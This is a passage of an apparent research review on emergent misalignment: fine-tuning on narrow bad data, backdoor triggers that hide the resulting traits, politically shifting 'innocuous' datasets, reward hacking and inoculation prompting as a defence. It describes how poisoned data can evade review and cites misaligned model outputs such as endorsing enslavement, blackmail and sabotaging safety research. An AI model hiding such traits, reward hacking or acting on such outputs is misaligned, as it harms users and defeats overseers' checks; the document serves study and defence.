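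The main test was a set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, how to make a quick buck, and what to do about a husband the user was fed up with. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including enslaving humans and baking the husband muffins laced with antifreeze. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, such as one for a napalm recipe, so it could easily have passed a test of refusals.

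The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts of their own and found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters.

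They also found that the misalignment tended to appear late. In five of the seven affected runs of open models, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the newly learned skill at writing insecure code. By contrast, Owain Evans, a member of the original team, had said in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code opened very early and then grew gradually. Early stopping may therefore help a careful developer with some models, but an attacker who controls the fine-tuning has no reason to stop early.

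The size threshold seems to be specific to insecure code. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as finding that rate in a model with only 14 billion parameters. Most later experiments use these advice datasets.

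### The same code under a different request

Betley and colleagues trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests and showed no broad misalignment. The other learned from the same insecure answers as the original model, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. This model showed essentially no misalignment on the eight questions, so the original model's misalignment had to depend on the requests, which are a form of training-time framing.

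The teaching frame did not stop the model from learning to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the educational models still did so at about the same rate as models trained without the frame. The frame only removed the broader lesson. The original team's explanation, as Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, is that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, so the examples no longer imply malicious intent. (Dubiński and colleagues later showed that the teaching frame can itself become a trigger.)

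In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The broad misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, even though the eight questions were still unrelated to code. A tester measuring T(M, C₀) would have found nothing wrong. Evans noted that much of such a dataset could be good examples, which would make the bad behaviour harder to notice.

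Less deliberate features of the context also mattered. Asking the eight questions inside a template that looked like the coding tasks produced more misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which has had only pretraining. When the speakers were labelled as a user and an assistant, 58.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when they were labelled as two users. A base model trained on secure code stayed below 3% with either set of labels.

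Evans suggests that the misalignment spreads, when nothing confines it, because every training example shows bad behaviour. The model could fit the data by being malicious only when asked for code, but nothing trains it to behave well elsewhere. The insecure-code data contains no ordinary prompts that would preserve ordinary behaviour, unlike the data used to train the sleeper agents.

If this is right, putting a trigger on every harmful example should not be enough to hide the resulting misalignment. The model would also need clean examples without the trigger to learn to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

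### Triggers without clean examples

An earlier experiment hid a misaligned persona behind a formatting instruction, but 97% of its data was ordinary, so either the instruction or the contrast with ordinary data could have confined the effect. To separate the two, Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed the ordinary data and trained three open models only on harmful advice. Every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

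Saxena then asked the usual eight questions with and without that instruction. Each cell below gives the rate of misaligned answers without the trigger, then with it.

| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 16.3% / 40.0% | 2.5% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 13.8% / 21.3% | 1.3% / 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 6.3% / 32.5% | 2.5% / 26.3% |

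The medical results go against Evans's account. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of good behaviour, yet the models gave almost no misaligned answers without the instruction. None of Qwen's 400 answers was misaligned, so the true rate on those questions is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. Adding the dataset's benign medical examples, about a third as many as the harmful ones, hardly changed the results. Misalignment rates were 0.2% to 0.5% without the trigger and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

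So framing alone can hide a trait, at least for some data. An attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning set would not need to mix harmful examples with clean ones, and a developer who looks for that kind of mixture would miss the problem. This could also happen by accident if the examples in a flawed dataset shared an unusual format. Anyone who read the examples would still see the harmful medical advice, though.

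The financial results are much weaker. Qwen gave misaligned answers 16.3% of the time with no trigger, which an ordinary test would easily catch. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are so common in general knowledge that a model cannot easily keep the bad advice separate. Making 20% of the financial data benign brought the untriggered rates down to 2.5% for Qwen, 6.3% for Llama and zero for Gemma. That undercuts Saxena's broader claim that contrast with clean data plays no role. All the financial and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests they come from about 80 answers each instead of 400.

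Saxena argues that the models responded to the trigger's meaning rather than its exact wording. Two rephrased versions of the formatting instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 21.8%, but both named the same tags. In another test, Saxena trained Qwen to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". Related phrases such as "it quacks like a duck" also worked, but they all contained the word "duck". A model that reacted only to those words would have produced much the same results. The distinction may not matter much to a defender, because in either case an attacker does not have to reproduce the trigger exactly.

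Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test and got an apparently opposite result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Every conversation had a trigger in the system prompt, and the training set included no clean data for contrast. They tried four triggers: a random code, a date, a rare persona and a number. With the trigger, the models gave misaligned answers 57% to 67% of the time. Under other system prompts, or none, they still did so 28% to 49% of the time.

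The two experiments disagree less than it seems if we compare only the financial data. Saxena's Llama model was misaligned without the trigger about 65% as often as with it, and for Zhao and colleagues' four models the figure ranged from 41% to 85%. It is less clear why misalignment from the medical and sports data so rarely appeared without the trigger. The format of Saxena's answers may explain it. The tags appeared in the harmful answers as well as in the requests, so a triggered answer began with text that, in fine-tuning, had only ever come before harmful advice. Zhao and colleagues' triggers left the answers unchanged. Neither experiment isolated the effect of this difference.

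### Training data that looks harmless

A careful reviewer might object to the insecure code or the bad medical advice. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used examples that most reviewers would approve. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced points of view. The answers were in dry academic prose and named no parties or politicians. The researchers checked that each answer was factually defensible, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning.

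They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored the political lean of every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p, the shift was

Δ(p) = average score after fine-tuning − average score before.

The average shift on topics outside economics was −0.186 for the model trained on right-leaning answers and +0.168 for the one trained on left-leaning answers. Opinions about holidays and food also shifted, but answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The models trained on right-leaning answers also became slightly more likely to choose "right" over "left", or "starboard" over "port", in questions about physical directions.

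When asked leading questions, right-trained models endorsed claims about race and IQ, and a left-trained model defended political violence. Graham and colleagues report that one model gave extreme answers to a benign prompt 28% of the time. The right-trained model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. The change therefore looks partly like a general tendency to say extreme things and only partly like an ideology.

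The shift was smaller on OpinionsQA, an outside test of political opinion, where the partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. It was also smaller in Gemma-3 12B. A developer who checked only the model's general abilities would have missed the shift, because the model's score on a mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original.

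These models have no trigger, so a tester who asks about politics can find the shift, but its cause is well hidden. Training GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace-advice examples meant for ordinary business use moved it about 90% as far to the left as training on the left-leaning economics answers had. An attacker could submit a dataset like that to a fine-tuning service, and a reviewer would have little reason to reject it.

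Models learned different things from the same content when its style changed. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the friendly tone of a chatbot, the political shift became weaker. They also rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. After training on these, GPT-4.1 pushed back less against users who described dangerous delusions, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

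Mixing in an equal amount of generic assistant data only partly prevented the shifts. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original in all ten topic areas, while the right-trained model still differed in two.

An easier precaution is to put a few training examples in the original model's prompt and see how its answers change. Five examples usually showed the direction of the political shift, though not its full size. The same test did not reveal the problem with the insecure-code data, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The result also depends on how the prompt presents the examples. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed identical harmful answers in a prompt either as demonstrations for the model to continue or as evidence from a third party, and found that their effects differed.

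### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most, then raised or lowered each one to see the effect.

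One feature with an especially strong effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a bad character, along with its other habits, because such a character makes the advice more probable.

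This fits the educational control well. If the user is a teacher who needs flawed code, an ordinary helpful character is already fairly likely to write it, so training should strengthen a bad character less.

The toxic persona feature could also give an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad effect on that test. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and finding an unknown disposition this way would be harder.

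Similar features appear in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that amplifying a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced several distinct kinds of misalignment, so a single "evil persona" is probably too simple an explanation.

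*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) separates the claim that a direction inside the model predicts and changes a behaviour from the claim that the model has a disposition it carries into contexts it was never trained on. Steering experiments support the first claim, but only tests in new contexts can establish the second.

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment without giving the model a bad character, simply by wearing away its safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned saw their alignment decline more. But Wang and colleagues saw equally strong effects after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues saw the effect in base models. The loss of safety training may therefore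 contribute to emergent misalignment, but it can't be the only cause.

Neither account explains why the model doesn't learn the narrower lesson, which would fit the data just as well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that it can, but only with an extra term in the training loss. This term, a KL penalty, grew as the probability distribution of the model's answers moved away from the original model's. With it, the model learned to give the bad advice without becoming misaligned in general. The general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one and held up better when they disturbed the model slightly. Training therefore tends to find the general solution unless something penalizes it.

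Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and propose a simpler rule, that prompts closer to the training data draw worse answers after fine-tuning. They measured how far the original model's activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero before fine-tuning. These figures come from the best-performing layer in each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers. Changing a dataset's format while keeping its content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

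Li and colleagues also dispute Soligo and colleagues' report that all emergent misalignment shares one internal direction. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of misbehaviour. A detector built on one kind of poisoned data might therefore miss misalignment caused by another.

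The persona hierarchy model also relies on a distance measured before training, but the distance is from the default persona instead of the training data. Zhao and colleagues tested which activations the learned habits depended on by replacing some of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. For habits confined to one system prompt, replacing the activations at that prompt had the larger effect, while for habits that spread, replacing those at the tokens that open the assistant's reply did. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, which would explain why a habit that depends on them appears everywhere.

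The four financial triggers fit this explanation reasonably well. The rare persona leaked least, at 28%, while the random code and the number each leaked at about 49%. A random string is unusual, but it doesn't prompt the model to adopt a different character. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one habit with no system prompt, habits it later learned under other prompts spread more widely, even when they were unrelated to the first. The same poisoned data could therefore implant a habit that stays hidden in one model and leaks in another, and a supplier of a later dataset would not necessarily know the model's training history.

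To confine the backdoors, Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty much like Soligo and colleagues', but applied it only to the model's answers under the default prompt. Misalignment under other prompts fell to 2–5%, while the rate with the trigger stayed at 60–69%. A similar penalty can also protect a model. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, it reduced how often a model cheated on coding tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt tested.

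An attacker who supplies only data cannot add a penalty to someone else's training procedure, but may not need one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on goblins and cheating, mixing in the original model's answers to ordinary prompts confined the habit about as well as the penalty did.

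## Inoculation prompting: framing used as a defence

The teaching frame in the insecure-code experiment let a model learn to write flawed code without becoming broadly misaligned. Two groups of researchers have since turned that effect into a method, in papers released together in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. During training only, the developer adds an inoculation prompt to request the unwanted trait and leaves the answers in the data unchanged.

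This could help a developer who has to train on flawed data, whether the flaws are accidental or deliberate.

### Capital letters without the Spanish

Tan and colleagues rewrote the worked solutions to short maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on these solutions, it learned both habits and carried them over to general chat prompts. A developer might want the capitals but not the Spanish. The data contains no answers in capitalised English, so the model cannot learn that combination by copying.

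The researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, left the questions and answers unchanged, and fine-tuned the model as before. Then they removed the prompt and tested the model on 100 chat prompts. It reliably answered in English, and often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

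Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its tendency to use capitals, for reasons the researchers could not identify. When they repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result depended on the test prompt. The Spanish-inoculated model gave capitalised English answers 35% of the time when told only that it was a helpful assistant, and 75% of the time when also told to be concise.

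Inoculation also worked when the two habits appeared in different examples. After training on a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included a prompt asking for Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

The same group then studied emergent misalignment using three narrow datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and unpopular tastes in art and music. A single training prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad misalignment from all three. The models kept the narrow habits, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. For that dataset, a placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of flawed code gave no protection. Prompts containing the word "malicious"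 brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" reduced it much less.

Wichers and colleagues focused on whether the model still learns what the developer wants it to learn. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. When the training prompt asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Two of the four inoculation prompts made it better at coding than it had been before training. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions.

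Another of their experiments shows that the method can act narrowly, mainly reducing the behaviour the prompt asks for. They trained a small model to confirm users' correct solutions to maths problems, which taught it to agree with wrong solutions as well. Training prompts that asserted the user was correct mostly reduced this tendency. Prompts that asked the model to praise the user mostly did not, though they did make it praise users less.

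### Less left to learn

Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation that uses the earlier notation for trait rates, T(M, C), with M₀ for the model before fine-tuning and C₀ for the default context. Let Cₛ be the default context with inoculation prompt s added. The training data reward the trait at some level T*. The sketch assumes that training continues until the model reaches this level in the context it is training in, so under the inoculation prompt the trait rises by T* − T(M₀, Cₛ). If a fraction k of this rise carries over to the default context, then

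change in the default rate = k × [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rewarded level is 0.90 and the untrained model shows the trait at a rate of 0.02 with no prompt. Ordinary training must close a gap of 0.88. If an inoculation prompt raises the untrained model's rate to 0.85, the remaining gap is 0.05. If all of the change carries over (k = 1), the default rate ends at 0.07 instead of 0.90. A weaker prompt that raised the rate to 0.30 would leave a gap of 0.60 and a final default rate of 0.62.

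*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea for individual answers. Let π₀ be the untrained model's probability of giving answer y to request x. The prompt's contribution is

A = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀),

which is large when the prompt makes the answer much more likely. Training on example answers implicitly rewards each answer according to how much more common it is in the data than in the model's own output. Adding the prompt during training therefore subtracts a multiple of A from that reward. If the prompt already accounts for the answer, training has little reason to change the model.

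The formula applies to wanted traits too, so a good inoculation prompt should leave them intact. Wichers and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 mini with training answers written to show two traits. When the answers were playful and brief, a training prompt asking for brevity removed nearly all the learned brevity and kept almost all the playfulness. But a prompt asking for playfulness blocked both traits when the answers were empathetic and playful. Playful answers already tend to be empathetic, so the prompt left the model little empathy to learn.

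If the explanation is right, developers can compare candidate prompts without any training by measuring how strongly each brings out the trait in the original model. In four settings, the correlation between this strength and the protection the prompt later gave was 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. With correlations as low as 0.57, a prompt can protect much less or more than the measure predicts. Three prompts that produced a lot of agreement with wrong maths answers worked poorly as inoculation. Replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" at the start of one prompt also made it much less effective.

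The coding experiment with Qwen-2-7B does not fit the formula at all. None of its inoculation prompts made the model cheat before fine-tuning, so the whole gap should have been left to learn, yet the prompts worked. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the model, which had only been pretrained, did not yet follow instructions. That would explain why their method of choosing prompts failed, but not why the prompts gave any protection.

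Tan and colleagues tested the role of elicitation more directly by changing what the model associated with a prompt. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, with "You are Alice" as the inoculation prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it answer in German as Bob too. So the prompt protected the model only if it already associated Alice with German. In a similar experiment with capital letters, a learned association gave weaker protection than a plain request.

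### A smaller lesson or a hidden one

There are two ways inoculation could reduce how often a model shows a trait by default. The prompt might leave the model with less to learn, which would be reassuring. Or the model might learn the trait in full but express it conditionally on the prompt, which would make the defence a backdoor.

In the invented example, with the strong prompt and k = 1, the gap between the prompted and default rates is 0.83 both before training (0.85 − 0.02) and after it (0.90 − 0.07). The model obeys a request for the trait about as readily as it did before. With the weak prompt, if only a fifth of the change carries over (k = 0.2), the default rate ends at 0.14. That looks like decent protection, but the gap has grown from 0.28 to 0.76, so training has hidden a disposition behind the prompt.

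Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of data, prompt and trait. The values were consistently close to 1, or a little lower where the effects were large. This favours the reassuring account, but the traits were ones that a prompt can easily produce, such as optimism and brevity.

A study of an "evil" persona supports both accounts to some degree. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice and scored its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.9 without protection and 31.5 with three inoculation prompts used in rotation. Random sentences and neutral instructions left 97% and 95% of the undefended score in place, although any prompt should have worked if it were only a label to attach the trait to. Inoculation prompts also made the malicious answers easier for the model to predict and nearly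 eliminated the push that training gave its activations in the "evil" direction, as one would expect if there was less to learn.

However, when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt at test time, most of the model's remaining evil behaviour disappeared, so part of what it had learned was tied to the training context. A single fixed prompt protected the model almost completely, but it also stopped the model from learning from the same data a harmless habit of writing in capitals.

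Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, repeated seven of the original experiments. They attribute part of the protection to the presence of a fixed prompt in training, whatever its content, because a model shows less of what it learned under a prompt when it is tested without that prompt. They used weaker models and a single run for each data point, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their criticism still means that comparing inoculation with training without a prompt overstates what inoculation does. A fair control would use an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

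*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether inoculation interferes with alignment pretraining, using three models of 6.9 billion parameters. Two were pretrained on text selected to give them aligned tendencies, and the third on unfiltered text. In all three, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from between 6.6% and 7.3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and they worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, whereas the trait should have returned in full if training had simply made it depend on the prompt.

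The formal finding that the two measures do not interfere is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the effect of inoculation was the same to within 3 percentage points, and the whole effect was about 7 points.

Overall, inoculation seems both to reduce how much of a trait the model learns and to confine some of what it does learn to certain prompts. The amount confined matters to an attacker because Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can bring the trait back.

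### Backdoors and traits in unrelated data

Most of these experiments deal with flawed data, but Tan and colleagues also tried the method on a deliberate backdoor. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger string in the user's request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. Like the model with triggered insecure code described earlier, it gave misaligned answers to general questions only when the string was present.

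They then trained again with an added system prompt, which they removed for testing. The defender in this scenario does not know the trigger or which examples carry it. A prompt that described the model as malicious when the user's message contained "an unusual token", and otherwise as helpful and harmless, largely disabled the trigger. A vaguer prompt, which mentioned only an unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token, also worked, as did one that named the real trigger. Two control prompts that mentioned no trigger, one describing a malicious assistant and the other an unusual behaviour, were much less effective.

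In the online discussion of the two papers, Tan's group suggested that the controls failed because they described only half the data, and that an inoculation prompt has to be consistent with the whole training set. But Wichers and colleagues had put prompts asking for cheating in front of a mixture of half cheating and half correct code, and all three prompts worked well. The two groups did not settle the disagreement. Their results may differ because the backdoored data contained a string that separated the bad examples from the good ones, so a model could learn a separate rule for the bad half, while nothing comparable marked the cheating examples.

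The backdoor result is encouraging because developers rarely know the trigger in advance. But the prompt contained a good guess about the attack. That guess would poorly describe the trigger in Zhang's software-agent experiment, which was ordinary text already on the target's machines, or the stated year that triggered the sleeper agents. Poisoned examples also made up half the training set, compared with 0.1% or less in the pretraining attacks. Nobody has shown that one added sentence can neutralise a backdoor taught by a handful of examples in a large, varied dataset.

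Inoculation prompts also have to be used while the model is learning the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model that already had a strong evil persona and trained it further on malicious advice. With their rotating inoculation prompts, its evil score ended only 0.7 points lower than without them. Single fixed prompts did somewhat better on a model with a milder persona, lowering its score from 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points. Someone who buys a model that already has a disposition implanted can therefore expect inoculation to help little.

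Tan and colleagues' other, more preliminary test against hidden traits involved subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's data that seem unrelated to it. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it produce about 30,000 lists of random numbers. Another copy of GPT-4.1, trained on these lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%.

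Adding a prompt about either loving or hating owls during training prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The model seems to have learned to use the word "owl" more than any particular attitude towards owls, and only prompts containing the word could account for that. This is a problem for defenders, because a prompt can fail even when it is a very good guess at the hidden trait, as the one about birds was.

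### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers studied supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that permits bad behaviour also changes what the model does during training. Asking for reward hacking is likely to produce more of it, but the developer hopes to prevent the wider misalignment that can follow.

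Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested inoculation prompting in 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which the models could exploit to pass tests without solving the problems. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to do this also began to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. When the system prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the hacking did not lead to broader misalignment. Preventing the hacking and making safety training more diverse also worked, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation was the most reliable of the measures tested.

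Outside researchers had no access to Anthropic's models or environments, so they had to rebuild the experiment. In the first attempt, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to hack but did not become consistently misaligned. Inoculation brought no measurable benefit, but the experiment could hardly have shown one with so little misalignment to prevent. A reader pointed out that average misalignment was even highest with a prompt asking the model to hack. One of the researchers replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

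Jose and Stastny had more success with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the obvious way to pass, and trained it five times under each condition. The misalignment score averaged ten measures, eight from conversations run by an automated auditor and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Without inoculation, the models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation, models still learned to hack, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never had.

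The researchers then asked whether the same framing would work if the model learned it earlier. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, held to that view in debates, and approved of its own hacks. But when it learned to hack in reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. The documents themselves had raised its misalignment in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

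So a frame in the training prompt prevented misalignment from spreading, while the same frame taught as a belief made it worse. Interviews are also a doubtful way to check a model, because this model's opinions about reward hacking were a misleading guide to what further training would do to it.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in commercial models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes using it in the "highest-risk settings" for reward hacking, alongside tools that help researchers spot mismatches between prompts and rewards. To look for unintended incentives, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for whether it might encourage power-seeking or broad attempts to change the world. No environment scored above 18, and the highest scores went to maths problems with an inoculation prompt. Automated reviews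 can therefore rate prompts meant to make training safer as the riskiest part of it, which may complicate automated searches for text added by an attacker.

Africa and Holmes (2026) add in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used the method as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite later work in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

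### Traits that a prompt cannot produce

If an inoculation prompt fails to bring out a trait, the model should still learn most of it during training, and safety-trained models often refuse to show harmful traits on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts for bad medical advice and similar traits often produced neither the bad advice nor broader misalignment. The researchers tried ten versions of one prompt and got the best results by asking the model to play a wicked advisor. In some other experiments, prompts could hardly produce the trait at all. The researchers therefore replaced the prompt with a small set of trained weights, called an inoculation adapter.

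A general prompt about malice worked on Tan and colleagues' three datasets, but *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* warns that more complex traits may need quite detailed prompts. A developer with only a rough idea of what to prevent might do better to change the training signal another way. Wichers and colleagues likewise found general instructions less effective than specific ones in their coding experiments.

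Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that inoculation becomes less effective as training gets longer, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model understands the prompt. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. They propose adding examples in which the model refuses such requests. With clean training data, inoculation did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, but one model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

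The need to describe the trait is probably inoculation prompting's most serious weakness against a deliberate attacker. Developers know to expect reward hacking, so they can write a prompt for it. But a secret loyalty could favour any company, government or person, and to write a specific prompt, the developer would have to suspect the right one before training began. A general prompt about hidden loyalties might work, as the prompt about "an unusual token" did, or it might fail, as the prompt about birds did.

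## Conditional misalignment: when the frame becomes a trigger

Most tests of inoculation remove the training prompt and then ask ordinary questions. This measures the default rate, T(M, C₀), but not how the model behaves when something like the training context returns. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues restored parts of that context to test inoculation and two simpler remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the flawed data with good data, and training on good data afterwards. Most of their models were conditionally misaligned, meaning they passed the ordinary test but gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data.

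The researchers asked the eight open-ended questions from the insecure-code study but changed the context around them. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and coherent answers that scored below 30 on alignment counted as misaligned. The researchers excluded unrequested code and recipes, so that a model trained on poisonous recipes would not count as misaligned just for offering another one. With the right cue, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to their training data.

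### Diluting the bad data

In the recipe experiment, every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe, with no other difference between the good and bad examples. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the set. For the test, the researchers wrote a sea-themed version of each question.

With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time to the fishing-trip question mentioned earlier, 4.3% of the time to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about a seafood dinner party. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, where openly misaligned models do worse. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, so the usual test would have caught the problem.

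A second experiment mixed insecure code with unrelated everyday chat conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, misalignment under this prompt reached 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. With 90%, it reached 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and below 2.1% in GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code.

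GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions even when only a tenth of the data was ordinary conversation. But under the coding prompt, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and some remained even at 5%. The original GPT-4o gave none under that prompt, so the prompt alone did not cause them.

On certain questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. This pattern does not show up in the averages, but it held across six training runs at the key mixtures. A smaller share of insecure code therefore does not guarantee a safer answer to any particular question.

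DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same split between triggered and ordinary prompts, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might type.

### Longer prompts and the dispute over dilution

Dilution had looked like a good defence when *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared it with several ways of restricting training, including a KL penalty. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study's most effective defence was to mix in general instruction examples that an aligned model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not.

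*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why later studies disagree about this. In Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, no single property of the added data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test, whose standard questions are short. Lengthening them changed the measured misalignment substantially.

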